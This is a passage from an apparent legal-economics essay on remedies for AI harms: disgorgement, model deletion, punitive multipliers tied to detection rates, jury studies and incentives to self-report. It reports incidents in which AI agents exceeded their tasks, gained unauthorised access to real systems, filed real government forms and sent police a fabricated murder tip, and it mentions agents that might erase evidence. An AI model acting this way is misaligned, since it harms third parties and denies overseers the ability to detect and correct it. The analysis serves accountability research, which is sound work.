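The penalties could be tiny. OpenAI has told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000. The state would get far more by counting each misled customer as a violation. A million users would bring the total to $2.5 billion, though the judge could set a lower figure.

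Abatement is an order to end a public nuisance, a condition that interferes with the rights or safety of the community. In California, it can include paying for the clean-up. A judge there ordered three paint companies to put $1.15 billion into a fund for removing lead paint from homes, though an appeals court narrowed the order and the companies settled for $305 million. In OpenAI's case, an abatement order might require the company to contain its test models better or pay to secure the systems its agents entered. Any payment would be based on the cost of the repair, so it need not match the victims' losses or OpenAI's gain.

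Disgorgement is harder to apply to these facts. Boone reports that Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from its allegedly risky practices, but the agents were running on experimental models, and OpenAI wasn't selling their attack to anyone. The state could try to recover at least three other kinds of gain.

The most direct profit to take is the money OpenAI saved on monitoring and secure test environments. The complaint alleges that the company deliberately omits or removes protections while it trains and experiments with its models, so the saving would follow from the alleged misconduct. Bonta would have to show what adequate protection would have cost, and OpenAI would presumably reply that no lab had yet worked out what was adequate.

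A second possibility is the money that customers paid because they believed OpenAI's promises about security. Some business customers may have relied on those promises, but probably few people bought a ChatGPT subscription because of how OpenAI isolates its unreleased models.

The third and potentially largest gain is the time OpenAI saved. The complaint says the company put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If unsafe testing brought a profitable model to market two months early, two months of its profit might be a fair measure of that gain. But the state would have to connect particular tests to a particular product, and OpenAI could point out that its models were still losing money, if they were.

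Since 2024, a California statute has allowed the attorney general, Rob Bonta, to seek disgorgement of profits, with the money going into a state fund for victims of consumer fraud. That statute is separate from the state's Unfair Competition Law, under which California's Supreme Court refused in 2003 to let a private company take a competitor's profits. The company had expected a commission of more than $30 million on a sale of military equipment to South Korea, and alleged that the competitor had won the contract with bribes. The court held that private plaintiffs under that law could recover only money or property in which they had an ownership interest.

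Private groups that use the same law therefore have to seek less. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Irreplaceable Education Fund brought with three other advocacy groups, targets Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over incidents in which AI models acted without human control. It asks for an injunction and no money.

### Deleting the model

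If a company's gain is the model itself, a regulator can try to take the model instead of money. The FTC first did this in 2019, in its case against Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that had used data from tens of millions of Facebook users to profile voters. The FTC ordered it to delete the data and any algorithms or equations that "originated, in whole or in part," from the data. Officials have called this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. Deleting the data alone would not be enough, because a trained model keeps working after its training data are gone.

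The first order probably had little effect on Cambridge Analytica, which had already gone bankrupt. Later orders affected working businesses. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models it developed with its users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete algorithms built with data that its weight-loss app collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete facial recognition models after its system wrongly identified customers as shoplifters.

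Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, thinks these orders were plausibly reasonable but that the rule behind them is not. Under this rule, which he calls "no bad bytes," a company must delete the whole model if any of its training data was unlawful, even if that data didn't make the model more valuable or cause any harm, and even if the company didn't know about it. He argues that disgorgement law does not clearly support model deletion, because ordinary disgorgement is limited to gains that the wrongdoing caused.

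Deleting a large model can cost its developer far more than the developer gained from the unlawful data. Suppose that the health adviser's developer spent $50 million training its model on ten million patient records, and that a hospital had no right to share 1,000 of them. If every record contributed equally to the model's value, and the model is worth what it cost to train, the developer gained $5,000 from those 1,000 records. Deleting the model would cost the developer $50 million and take the adviser away from patients who rely on it.

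Wilf-Townsend is especially worried about private lawsuits. A plaintiff with a small claim could threaten a company's most valuable asset, and the company might pay far more than the claim is worth to remove the threat. When he wrote, no court had ruled on model deletion and no American statute specifically provided for it. The parties to a large case can avoid the issue by settling. In the $1.5 billion copyright settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated book files but did not have to delete its models.

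He proposes keeping the remedy but applying the traditional tests for orders that courts make under their equitable powers, which let judges do what is fair in the circumstances. A judge would consider how culpable the company was, compare the hardship to each side and to third parties, and check whether a narrower order would do, such as having the developer retrain the model without the 1,000 records. Deletion would remain available against a company that knowingly built its whole product from stolen data.

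His approach is sensible for companies that regulators are likely to catch, but a strictly proportionate order, like any disgorgement, deters poorly when discovery is unlikely. A developer that expects to be caught only one time in ten, and to lose only the value of the unlawful data if caught, will use the data. A harsher remedy may then be necessary, but the harshness of model deletion is arbitrary because it depends on how much lawful data and computing power went into the model, which has nothing to do with the developer's chance of escaping discovery.

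## How large must a multiplier be when most harm goes untraced?

A court can adjust a multiplier to the company's chance of escaping payment, which it cannot do with model deletion. If a company pays for only one injury in ten, each payment should be ten times the loss.

The idea of a multiplier is more than 200 years old. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, finds versions of it in Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham, and credits its place in modern economics to Gary Becker's 1968 article on crime and punishment. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, use it to work out when American courts should award punitive damages and how large they should be.

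### The rule

Suppose an injury causes a loss of h, and the company pays for a share p of such losses. If a court orders total damages of D whenever a victim succeeds, the company pays p × D per injury on average. That average should equal the loss:

p × D = h, so D = h/p

Of this total, h is ordinary compensation. The punitive part is the rest:

h/p − h = h(1 − p)/p

In the health-adviser case, h is $100,000 and p is one in ten. Each successful victim should therefore receive $1 million, of which $900,000 is punitive.

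| Tracing rate | Multiplier | Total for each successful victim | Punitive part | Ratio of punitive to compensatory damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | $200,000 | $100,000 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | $1 million | $900,000 | 9 to 1 |
| 1 in 50 | 50 | $5 million | $4.9 million | 49 to 1 |

In every row the company expects to pay $10 million for the 100 injuries, the same as if every victim had collected $100,000. In the bottom row, though, the payments are very uneven, because only two victims a year succeed on average, and in about one year in eight nobody does.

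A smaller multiplier would sometimes be enough. If victims trace one injury in ten, any multiplier above two makes adding the $2 million safeguard cheaper for the company than leaving it out. But to use the smaller figure, a judge would have to know what the safeguard costs, and the company would still skip a $9 million safeguard that was worth having. With a multiplier of ten, the judge needs to know only the harm and p, the fraction of injuries that victims trace.

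The bottom row's ratio of 49 to 1 is far above the single-digit ratios that the US Supreme Court has said the Constitution will usually allow. Florida's general cap also limits a victim with a $100,000 loss to $600,000 in total. Under that cap, the company expects to pay $6 million if victims trace one injury in ten, so it installs the safeguard. If they trace one in fifty, it expects to pay $1.2 million and does not install it.

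The p in the formula is a share of the harm, which can differ a lot from the share of injuries. Suppose ten of the 100 injuries are severe and cost $550,000 each, while the other 90 cost $50,000 each. The total is still $10 million. Severely injured people have more reason to look for a cause and hire a lawyer, so suppose that five severe cases and five mild ones end in payment. The company has then paid for one injury in ten but $3 million of the harm, or 30%. The right multiplier is about 3.3, and a multiplier of ten would charge the company $30 million.

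If the company has hidden the whole practice, the rule makes payments rarer and larger. If the chance of discovery is one in ten and all 100 victims collect after discovery, the company would owe each victim $1 million, or $100 million at once. If the chance of discovery is 50% and victims then trace one injury in ten, the multiplier is 20.

The formula does not depend on how badly the company behaved. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the law's emphasis on reprehensible conduct. They also doubt that punitive damages do much to punish corporations, since shareholders and customers often bear the cost instead of the employees responsible. Calandrillo (2012) goes further and argues that courts must award punitive damages even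 for unremarkable conduct if the defendant has escaped liability before, whether through cunning or luck. He also argues that enormous awards for merely offensive conduct can deter too much and raise prices.

Florida allows punitive damages only when the plaintiff has evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. A company that was only ordinarily careless therefore owes none, even if it pays for just one in fifty of the injuries it causes.

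### Rates measured elsewhere

Researchers can't estimate p, the share of injuries that are traced, from lawsuits alone, because lawsuits cover only traced injuries. They also have to find the untraced ones, as they have done for medical negligence and corporate fraud.

Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched the hospital records of 31,429 randomly sampled patients, treated in New York State in 1984, with statewide data on malpractice claims. A review of the records identified 280 patients injured by negligent care, only eight of whom had filed a claim. After weighting the sample, the researchers estimated that 1.53% of such patients filed claims, which would call for a multiplier of about 65. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 3.2%, and even the top of that range implies a multiplier of about 31. Not every claim is paid, so the share of injuries that doctors and hospitals paid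 for was probably lower still.

A cruder calculation gives a multiplier of only 7.6, since Localio and colleagues estimated that the state had 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims. But the two totals largely describe different patients, because most claims in the sample concerned events that the reviewers did not count as negligent injuries. Those claims also make a multiplier of 65 risky, because unless courts reliably reject the unfounded ones, doctors who did nothing wrong will also pay 65 times the loss.

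Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated how much corporate fraud comes to light by studying what happened when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the scandal at its client Enron in 2001. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who examined them unusually closely, as did regulators, investors and journalists. Three times as much fraud came to light at these companies as at others, according to University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*. If Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, about one fraud in three normally comes to light, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds too, so the true share could be lower, which makes three a minimum for the multiplier.

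The fraud figure is a discovery probability, while the medical figure is closer to a tracing rate, so averaging them and applying the result to a chatbot would make no sense. Injuries from a chatbot's health advice could be easier to trace than those from a surgeon's mistakes, because the company may have stored every word of the advice. They could also be harder to trace, because a user who stays at home with a dangerous infection leaves no hospital record to review.

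A regulator could apply the medical method directly to the health adviser. It would draw a random sample of conversations, ask doctors to find out what happened to the users, and check how many of the injured had received payment. The sample would have to be large. If the doctors found 50 injuries and the company had paid for five, the estimate would be 10%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 22%, which corresponds to multipliers from about 30 down to less than five.

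### What incident databases count

Databases of AI incidents might seem an easier source to use. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which an AI agent acted clearly against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and showed some deception.

A catalogue like this proves that a type of failure happens, which can help a plaintiff show that a company should have foreseen it. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) expects that a larger body of reports would also show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them. Judges could use both kinds of evidence to decide what counts as reasonable care.

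But nobody can calculate p from the catalogue, because nobody knows how many incidents it leaves out. No agent in METR's cases effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent that erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue.

Searching a company's records systematically is better, though the results are easy to misread. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. BTW Media warns against dividing incidents by runs to get a failure rate. The runs differed in model, configuration and opportunity, and the three incidents involved six runs, four of which reached the same organisation. Even a sound failure rate would measure failures per run, whereas p measures payments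 per unit of harm.

The first search was also incomplete because it missed a batch of transcripts. That batch included a cybersecurity test from January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that a wider search found the incident. That search covered about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

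Two independent searches of the same records would give a rough estimate of how many incidents both had missed. Suppose one team finds 20 incidents, a second finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams have found 25. The true total is likely to be higher than 30, because incidents that are hard to spot tend to escape both teams. An outside search could supply the second list. For example, under an initial eight-week agreement, Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information with it.

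### Found in the company's own logs

Incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 show how much the chance of discovery can depend on the company. One of its models was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer explains that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. The model filed one visa application in May and 19 in August, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The department processed none of them.

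In another of the incidents, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a fabricated tip about an unsolved murder. According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the company told the police on 7 October. So Anthropic took 72 days to find the incident and nine more to report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

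The police had received the tip in July, but it ended up in spam. Neither they nor the State Department appears to have known that an AI model was responsible until Anthropic told them. Kahn writes that Anthropic seems to have discovered the incidents only while searching back through its logs. The incidents did little damage, so no multiplier would have applied. But if the tip had led detectives to pursue an innocent man, he would have had almost no chance of tracing the harm to Anthropic without those logs.

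The White House reacted quickly through its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which announced on 9 October that "Companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). This was the task force's first action (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*), and Kahn considers it the closest the Trump administration had come to mandating anything from AI companies. Aydogan notes that the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. Later that month, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling such incidents, including preserving evidence and keeping tamper-resistant logs.

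If disclosure works, courts can use smaller multipliers. Raising the chance of discovery from one in ten to one in two cuts the multiplier from ten to two.

### The profit from hiding

A company can also lower p, and a multiplier gives it more reason to. Suppose the health-adviser company stops storing conversations, and the tracing rate falls from 10% to 2%. If courts award only compensation, the company's expected payments fall from $1 million to $200,000, a saving of $800,000. With a fixed multiplier of ten, they fall from $10 million to $2 million, so the company saves $8 million, ten times as much.

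In principle, a judge who learns that only 2% of injuries are now traceable can raise the multiplier to 50, so that the company again expects to pay $10 million. But the judge has to notice the drop, and a company that is good at hiding the injuries it causes will seem to have caused few.

A separate penalty for destroying records may be more practical. If the chance of proving what the company did is one in four, the penalty would have to exceed $32 million to outweigh an $8 million saving. Judges could also presume that missing logs would have supported the victim, much as the EU's Product Liability Directive lets them presume a defect in some cases. Either approach needs a binding rule about which logs a company must keep, but the federal practices are voluntary.

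A multiplier can also raise p, the tracing rate. A claim worth $1 million attracts lawyers who would not take one worth $100,000. If the tracing rate doubles from 10% to 20% as a result, a multiplier of ten makes the company pay $20 million for $10 million of harm. The court should therefore use the tracing rate that will exist once everyone knows about the multiplier, which it cannot estimate from past claims. Paying part of the award to the state would reduce this effect and discourage unfounded claims.

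### One multiplier for every company

Estimating p for each defendant is so hard that legislators often set a single multiplier, such as the treble damages of American antitrust law. Polinsky and Shavell emphasise that a single multiplier will be too high for some defendants and too low for others.

Two companies might each run an AI health adviser that causes $10 million of harm. One keeps excellent records, and its victims collect for 18% of the harm. The other keeps almost none, and its victims collect for 2%. If a legislature sets the multiplier at ten because the average is 10%, the company with excellent records expects to pay $18 million, which is $8 million more than the harm it caused. The other expects to pay $2 million, a fifth of the harm it caused.

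Craswell's own objection is that a single multiplier can deter too much even if it is not too high for any company, because careful companies are often less likely to have to pay. For instance, a prosecutor may leave them alone if they seem to be making an effort.

His example is a firm with a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would cause $6 million of damage. By changing its operations, the firm could limit the damage to $5 million. The expected harm would fall from $60,000 to $50,000, so the change is worth making if it costs less than $10,000. But if the firm has only a 25% chance of having to pay for a leak, whether or not it makes the change, and would owe only compensation, the change would reduce its expected payments by just $2,500. Multiplying damages by four would raise that saving to $10,000.

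Now suppose the change also reduces the firm's chance of having to pay from 25% to 10%. With compensation alone, its expected payment falls by exactly $10,000, from $15,000 to $5,000, so it has the right incentive without a multiplier. A multiplier of four would raise the saving to $40,000, and the firm would be willing to spend up to four times what the improvement is worth.

| Chance of paying before the change | Chance of paying after it | Best single multiplier |
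|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 4 |
| 25% | 20% | 2 |
| 25% | 10% | 1 |
| 25% | 5% | 0.8 |

Recalculating the multiplier for each firm would still work, but it leads to odd results that a judge would probably struggle to justify. In the third row, a careless firm would get a multiplier of four and pay $24 million for a leak, while a careful firm would get a multiplier of ten and pay $50 million for a smaller leak.

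For AI companies, taking more care may often raise the chance of having to pay, since one of the main ways to be careful is to monitor the system closely. A developer that logs everything its agents do and searches the logs finds more incidents and creates more evidence against itself. If the change in Craswell's example raised the firm's chance of having to pay from 25% to 30%, its expected payment would be $15,000 with or without the change. The firm would save nothing by improving, and no single multiplier could fix this, because multiplying both payments by the same number leaves them equal.

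How precise the multiplier must be depends on the liability rule. Craswell points out that if companies could always avoid liability by meeting a clear standard that courts applied without error, penalties could rise without limit and still not deter useful activity. The penalty has to be about right under strict liability, or under a negligence standard that companies can't predict. Companies can't yet predict the negligence standard for AI, since courts are still deciding basic questions such as whether a chatbot is a product.

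### Conduct that should stop altogether

Damages set by multiplying the harm act as a price, so a company whose gain exceeds the harm can pay and carry on. That is acceptable if the gain is a real benefit to society. Keith Hylton (1998), in *Punitive Damages and the Economic Theory of Penalties*, argues that when conduct has no social value, courts should instead make sure the wrongdoer can't expect to profit, so that the conduct stops. Polinsky and Shavell also mention this as a possible reason for punitive damages against people who gain from malicious acts.

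Suppose the company secretly programs its adviser to frighten healthy users into buying a test they don't need, and earns $10 million. Many buyers can't prove that they would otherwise have refused the test, so courts recognise only $4 million of loss. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the 1/p rule multiplies that loss by ten and sets damages at $40 million. On average, the company pays $4 million and keeps $6 million. Damages would have to exceed $100 million for the scheme to lose money on average.

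Removing the gain still requires an estimate of p, the chance of discovery, but a judge can safely guess low. If p might be either 5% or 10%, the judge can assume 5% and order more than $200 million, because no amount of this fraud is useful. Setting the multiplier too high would be risky in the case of the missing safeguard. The health adviser is a useful product, and a company that feared payments far above the harm might withdraw it or have it tell everyone with a headache to see a doctor.

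### A lower payment for those who report

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, 1994) shows how a regulator can persuade companies to report themselves without weakening deterrence. A company that reports itself pays slightly less than it would expect to pay if it stayed silent.

The company that hid its engineers' memo has caused $10 million of harm, has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, and would have to pay $100 million if it were. Silence therefore costs it $10 million on average, so it is better off reporting if the regulator will accept $9.9 million from a company that reports. This discount barely weakens the company's original incentive to install the $2 million safeguard, because it lowers the expected payment only from $10 million to $9.9 million. The regulator saves the cost of an investigation, and the victims find out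 what happened to them.

The discount already looks large relative to the $100 million, and it must not be much larger. If the regulator waived the whole payment, the company could leave out the safeguard, report the injuries and keep the $2 million.

Self-reporting also makes the exact value of p less important. A company that discloses everything pays roughly the value of the harm it caused, without a multiplier. Only a company that stays silent risks paying the multiplied sum, so a court can deliberately set the multiplier too high. With a multiplier of 20 instead of 10, silence would cost $20 million on average, while a company that reported would still pay about $10 million.

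On 12 November, officials from the same task force that had threatened companies in October urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months, so that AI companies would report critical incidents. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, attributes this account to an unnamed administration official because the meeting was not public.

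Limiting regulatory liability alone would not protect a company from private lawsuits. Hoefer warns that a candid report may say what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, which could help a plaintiff as much as anyone trying to prevent the next incident. If courts award only compensation, the company with the hidden memo expects to pay $1 million if it stays silent and $10 million if it reports and all 100 victims sue. Forgiving a regulator's fine doesn't close that $9 million gap. A penalty for silence would close it if it exceeded $90 million on top of the compensation, which brings the total back to $100 million and the multiplier back to ten. The government could instead keep the reports out of court, but victims would then lose evidence they need, and deterrence would depend on the regulators whose penalties the task force wants to limit.

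A company can also report only the incidents it has found. If it risks a penalty only for incidents it knew about, it is safer not to search its logs. Charging the multiplied sum whether or not the company knew would give it a reason to search, particularly if the reporting deadline were counted from the date of the incident. For the Philadelphia tip, the deadline would have been counted from 18 July instead of 28 September.

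## Do judges and juries set damages to deter?

American courts are seldom free to follow the 1/p rule when a company pays for only a small share of the harm it causes. In experiments, jurors mostly ignored the chance that a defendant would escape liability, even when researchers told them what it was.

### The constitutional limits

Ira Gore, an Alabama doctor, bought a new BMW for about $40,000 and found out nine months later that the company had repainted it before the sale. BMW's policy was not to disclose repairs costing up to 3% of a car's price. The jury put Gore's loss at $4,000 and awarded him another $4 million in punitive damages.

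BMW had sold nearly 1,000 repainted cars as new across the country, so the $4 million award was roughly what the 1/p rule would give if Gore was the only buyer who ever found out. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) point out in *Assessing Punitive Damages* that deterrence theory supports a relatively high award here, because a hidden paint job is hard to detect. Alabama's Supreme Court halved the award because the jury had counted sales in other states. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that even $2 million, 500 times the loss, was so excessive that it violated due process. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, and the civil penalties for similar misconduct, but added that a higher ratio might be justified when an injury is hard to detect.

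In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court was less receptive to that argument. State Farm had refused to settle a claim against its customer Curtis Campbell, exposing him to a judgment far above his coverage. Utah's courts awarded $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. Utah's Supreme Court relied partly on testimony that State Farm would be punished in at most one case in 50,000, which under the 1/p rule would call for $50 billion. The US Supreme Court replied that this had little to do with the harm to the Campbells. It said that few awards much above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional, and that 1 to 1 might be the limit where compensation is already substantial. Utah's Supreme Court then reduced the punitive damages to about $9 million, a ratio of 9 to 1.

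*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is potentially a bigger obstacle. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages, after her lawyer asked the jury to think about all the other Oregon smokers like her husband. The Court held that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people who are not part of the case, although it may consider their injuries when judging how reprehensible the conduct was. Yet the 1/p rule makes the company pay one victim for injuries to others who never sued. A plaintiff could argue that a multiplier only corrects for the chance of escape, as *BMW v. Gore* seemed to permit. The sum is the same either way, so the result may depend on how the judge words the jury's instructions. (Oregon's Supreme Court later upheld the widow's full award on a point of state procedure, so a ratio of 97 to 1 survived, but few plaintiffs can count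 on that.)

The highest whole single-digit ratio, 9 to 1, satisfies the 1/p rule only if victims trace at least one injury in ten. The table applies several ratios to the health adviser, which causes $10 million of harm a year without its $2 million safeguard.

| Highest ratio allowed | Total payment per victim | Lowest tracing rate at which the company pays for all the harm | Expected payment if 1 in 10 is traced | Expected payment if 1 in 50 is traced |
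|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | $200,000 | 1 in 2 | $2 million | $0.4 million |
| 4 to 1 | $500,000 | 1 in 5 | $5 million | $1 million |
| 9 to 1 | $1 million | 1 in 10 | $10 million | $2 million |

If the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is 9 to 1 and victims trace one injury in fifty, the company expects to pay exactly as much in damages as the safeguard costs, so it has no financial reason to install it. At a ratio of 1 to 1, the company reaches that point at a higher tracing rate, one injury in ten.

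In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), which concerned the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the Supreme Court limited punitive damages in maritime cases to a 1 to 1 ratio with compensatory damages. It started from the median ratio in samples of past verdicts. Hersch and Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages by Numbers*, argue that this has no sound scientific basis as an upper limit. By definition, about half of all awards lie above the median, and the median doesn't measure how often companies escape liability. A low ratio might be right for an enormous oil spill, which is hard to hide, but that reasoning wouldn't apply to a chatbot's bad medical advice.

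### Jurors who know the odds

Even within these limits, juries could award more when companies are likely to escape liability. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (1999), in *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, tested whether people do this without being given a formula. They recruited 699 adults in Phoenix, Arizona, who were eligible for jury service, and gave each three injury cases. In one, a five-year-old swallowed allergy pills from a bottle whose "childproof" cap did not meet federal standards. In every case, compensation was $200,000 and the company's annual profit was around $150 million. The researchers varied only the share of such cases in which the company pays: one in 100, one in ten or one in five. They also told participants that punitive damages are meant to deter as well as to punish.

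| Share of cases in which the company pays | Average punitive award | Punitive award under the 1/p rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $894,000 | $19.8 million |
| 1 in 10 | $973,000 | $1.8 million |
| 1 in 5 | $1,012,000 | $0.8 million |

The small differences between the awards are statistically insignificant, and they run in the wrong direction. At one in five, participants awarded somewhat more than the rule requires, and at one in 100, less than a twentieth of it. (The averages are geometric means, which a few huge awards barely move. A company's expected costs depend on the ordinary mean, which would be higher.)

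Perhaps the participants cared about deterrence but had never thought about its link with detection. The researchers therefore surveyed 84 law students at the University of Chicago, where first-year courses teach the theory. In one question, a judge cancelled $300,000 in punitive damages against an extremely reckless employer because the injured worker had been certain to sue and collect. About 84% of the students disagreed with the judge. In another question, 75% opposed raising tax penalties in Utah to make up for a shortage of tax inspectors there.

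The Utah policy treats people in two states differently for the same offence, which might explain some of the opposition. The researchers also did not ask about the case that matters most for AI companies, in which a judge raises an award because most victims never find out. People may more readily accept an increased award for a hidden wrong than a cancelled punishment for an obvious one. Schkade and colleagues suspect that when a low chance of detection does raise awards, it is because stealth makes people angrier. If so, a company that concealed the engineers' memo might face a large award, while one whose victims mistook their injuries for ordinary illness would not.

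### Why dollar awards vary so much

*Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) found that jurors can't consistently turn outrage into money, which makes outrage an inconsistent basis for damages. In the study, 899 jury-eligible people considered personal injury cases. The study collected ratings of how outrageous the company's conduct was and how severely the company deserved punishment, both on scales from 0 to 6, and punitive awards in dollars.

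The researchers then drew random groups of 12 responses and treated each group's median as the verdict of an imaginary jury. Feigenson's review of the wider research programme, *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (2003), reports that pairs of these juries agreed closely about outrage and punishment, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.89, but that the correlation for dollar awards was only 0.42.

The dollar scale has no upper limit, and jurors don't agree on what a given amount means. Two jurors can both rate a company's conduct at 5 out of 6, yet one may think it deserves $500,000 and the other $50 million. Feigenson objects that 0.42 is not obviously low for such an open-ended judgment. Law school admission scores predict first-year grades about as well.

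In an experiment reported in *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, by Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, deliberation made awards more variable and tended to raise them. As Feigenson describes it, more than 3,000 people watched a video of a case, gave their own verdicts and then deliberated in over 500 mock juries of six. When a jury awarded anything, the award exceeded its median member's initial figure 83% of the time. In 27% of cases, it was at least as high as the highest figure any member had started with.

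Unpredictable awards do not necessarily ruin deterrence. A company with an equal chance of paying $1 million or $19 million expects to pay $10 million on average. If it cares only about that average, it has the same incentive as if it faced a certain $10 million bill. But Sunstein and colleagues note that real managers dislike the risk of enormous awards and may become too cautious. Awards also create the wrong incentive if their average is wrong, as it was when the company was likely to escape.

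### Jurors who get the formula

Polinsky and Shavell proposed giving jurors instructions with a table that converts the chance of escaping liability into a multiplier. In *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, Viscusi (2000) tested this on 353 jury-eligible people. According to Feigenson, 7% gave no figure for the deterrence part of the award and 78% gave a wrong one, leaving 15% who got it right. When the company had a 99% chance of escaping liability, the correct punitive award under the table was 99 times the compensation, but participants on average used a multiple of less than two.

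Many participants instead moved towards a number they had heard elsewhere, such as the sum the plaintiff's lawyer requested or an award in a news report. Viscusi concludes that awards would probably remain unpredictable even with a formula. Feigenson thinks the instructions were partly responsible. They included several hundred words on deterrence, then asked for a separate punishment figure and told jurors to choose an amount between the two. In a simpler version, jurors would estimate only how many victims in a hundred are likely to be paid, and the judge would do the multiplication. That would remove the arithmetic errors, but jurors who want to punish might still adjust their estimate to reach the total they have in mind.

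Another of Viscusi's experiments is more troubling for anyone who wants AI companies to test their products. It described a carmaker that left a defective electrical system in its cars, causing ten burn deaths a year. Some participants read that the company had first compared the cost of a repair with the value of the lives it would save. The median punitive award against this company was ten times as high as against one that had done no analysis. The geometric mean was only about one and a half times as high, a difference that Feigenson notes was not statistically significant by the usual standard. When the company valued a life at $4 million instead of $800,000, the median award nearly tripled. Participants may have remembered the Ford Pinto, a car notorious for its fuel tank and for a cost-benefit analysis of burn deaths, or they may have used the $4 million as a starting point for their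 award.

An AI developer that follows the government's practice and values a life at $14.2 million in a safety assessment might therefore fare worse before a jury than one that never made an assessment. That is the wrong incentive, because developers have to compare costs and risks to know which safeguards are worth having.

### Objections to the experiments

Exxon helped fund much of the mock-jury research while it was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker*, the Supreme Court declined to rely on the studies for that reason. In *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, Vidmar (2004) raises the funding but focuses on the methods. Participants saw brief summaries instead of a full trial, and they didn't hear the defendant argue for a lower figure. In real cases, judges can also reduce an excessive award afterwards.

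Real punitive awards are rarer than the experiments might suggest. Vidmar and Mary Rose counted an average of about 23 a year in Florida's state courts from 1989 to 1998, and only slightly over 7% of them were in product liability cases. That is fewer than two a year, which is a reason to lower expectations of punitive awards in the chatbot cases there. These objections weaken the claim that juries are out of control, but they do much less to support the idea that juries apply the 1/p rule, which neither the experiments nor the records of real awards support.

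### Recent awards against technology companies

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided *K.G.M. v. Meta and Google*, brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. It found that both companies had been negligent in designing their platforms, had failed to warn users and had acted with malice, according to Fathom's *The Tort Storm Has Arrived*. The case was a test for about 2,000 similar lawsuits.

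The punitive award doubles the payment, which is the right multiplier only if the companies would pay for half of the harm without it. Suppose the 2,000 claimants are a tenth of the young people who suffered comparable harm, and all of them win. The right multiplier would then be ten, and with the jury's multiplier of two the companies would pay for only a fifth of the harm. They would still owe $12 billion, at $6 million per claimant.

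The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026) and also denied the companies a new trial (Sunil, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube is contesting the verdict too (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026).

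*Benavides v. Tesla* produced a much larger award. In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for his phone. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put the losses at $129 million and found Tesla one-third at fault, making it liable for about $43 million in compensation. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

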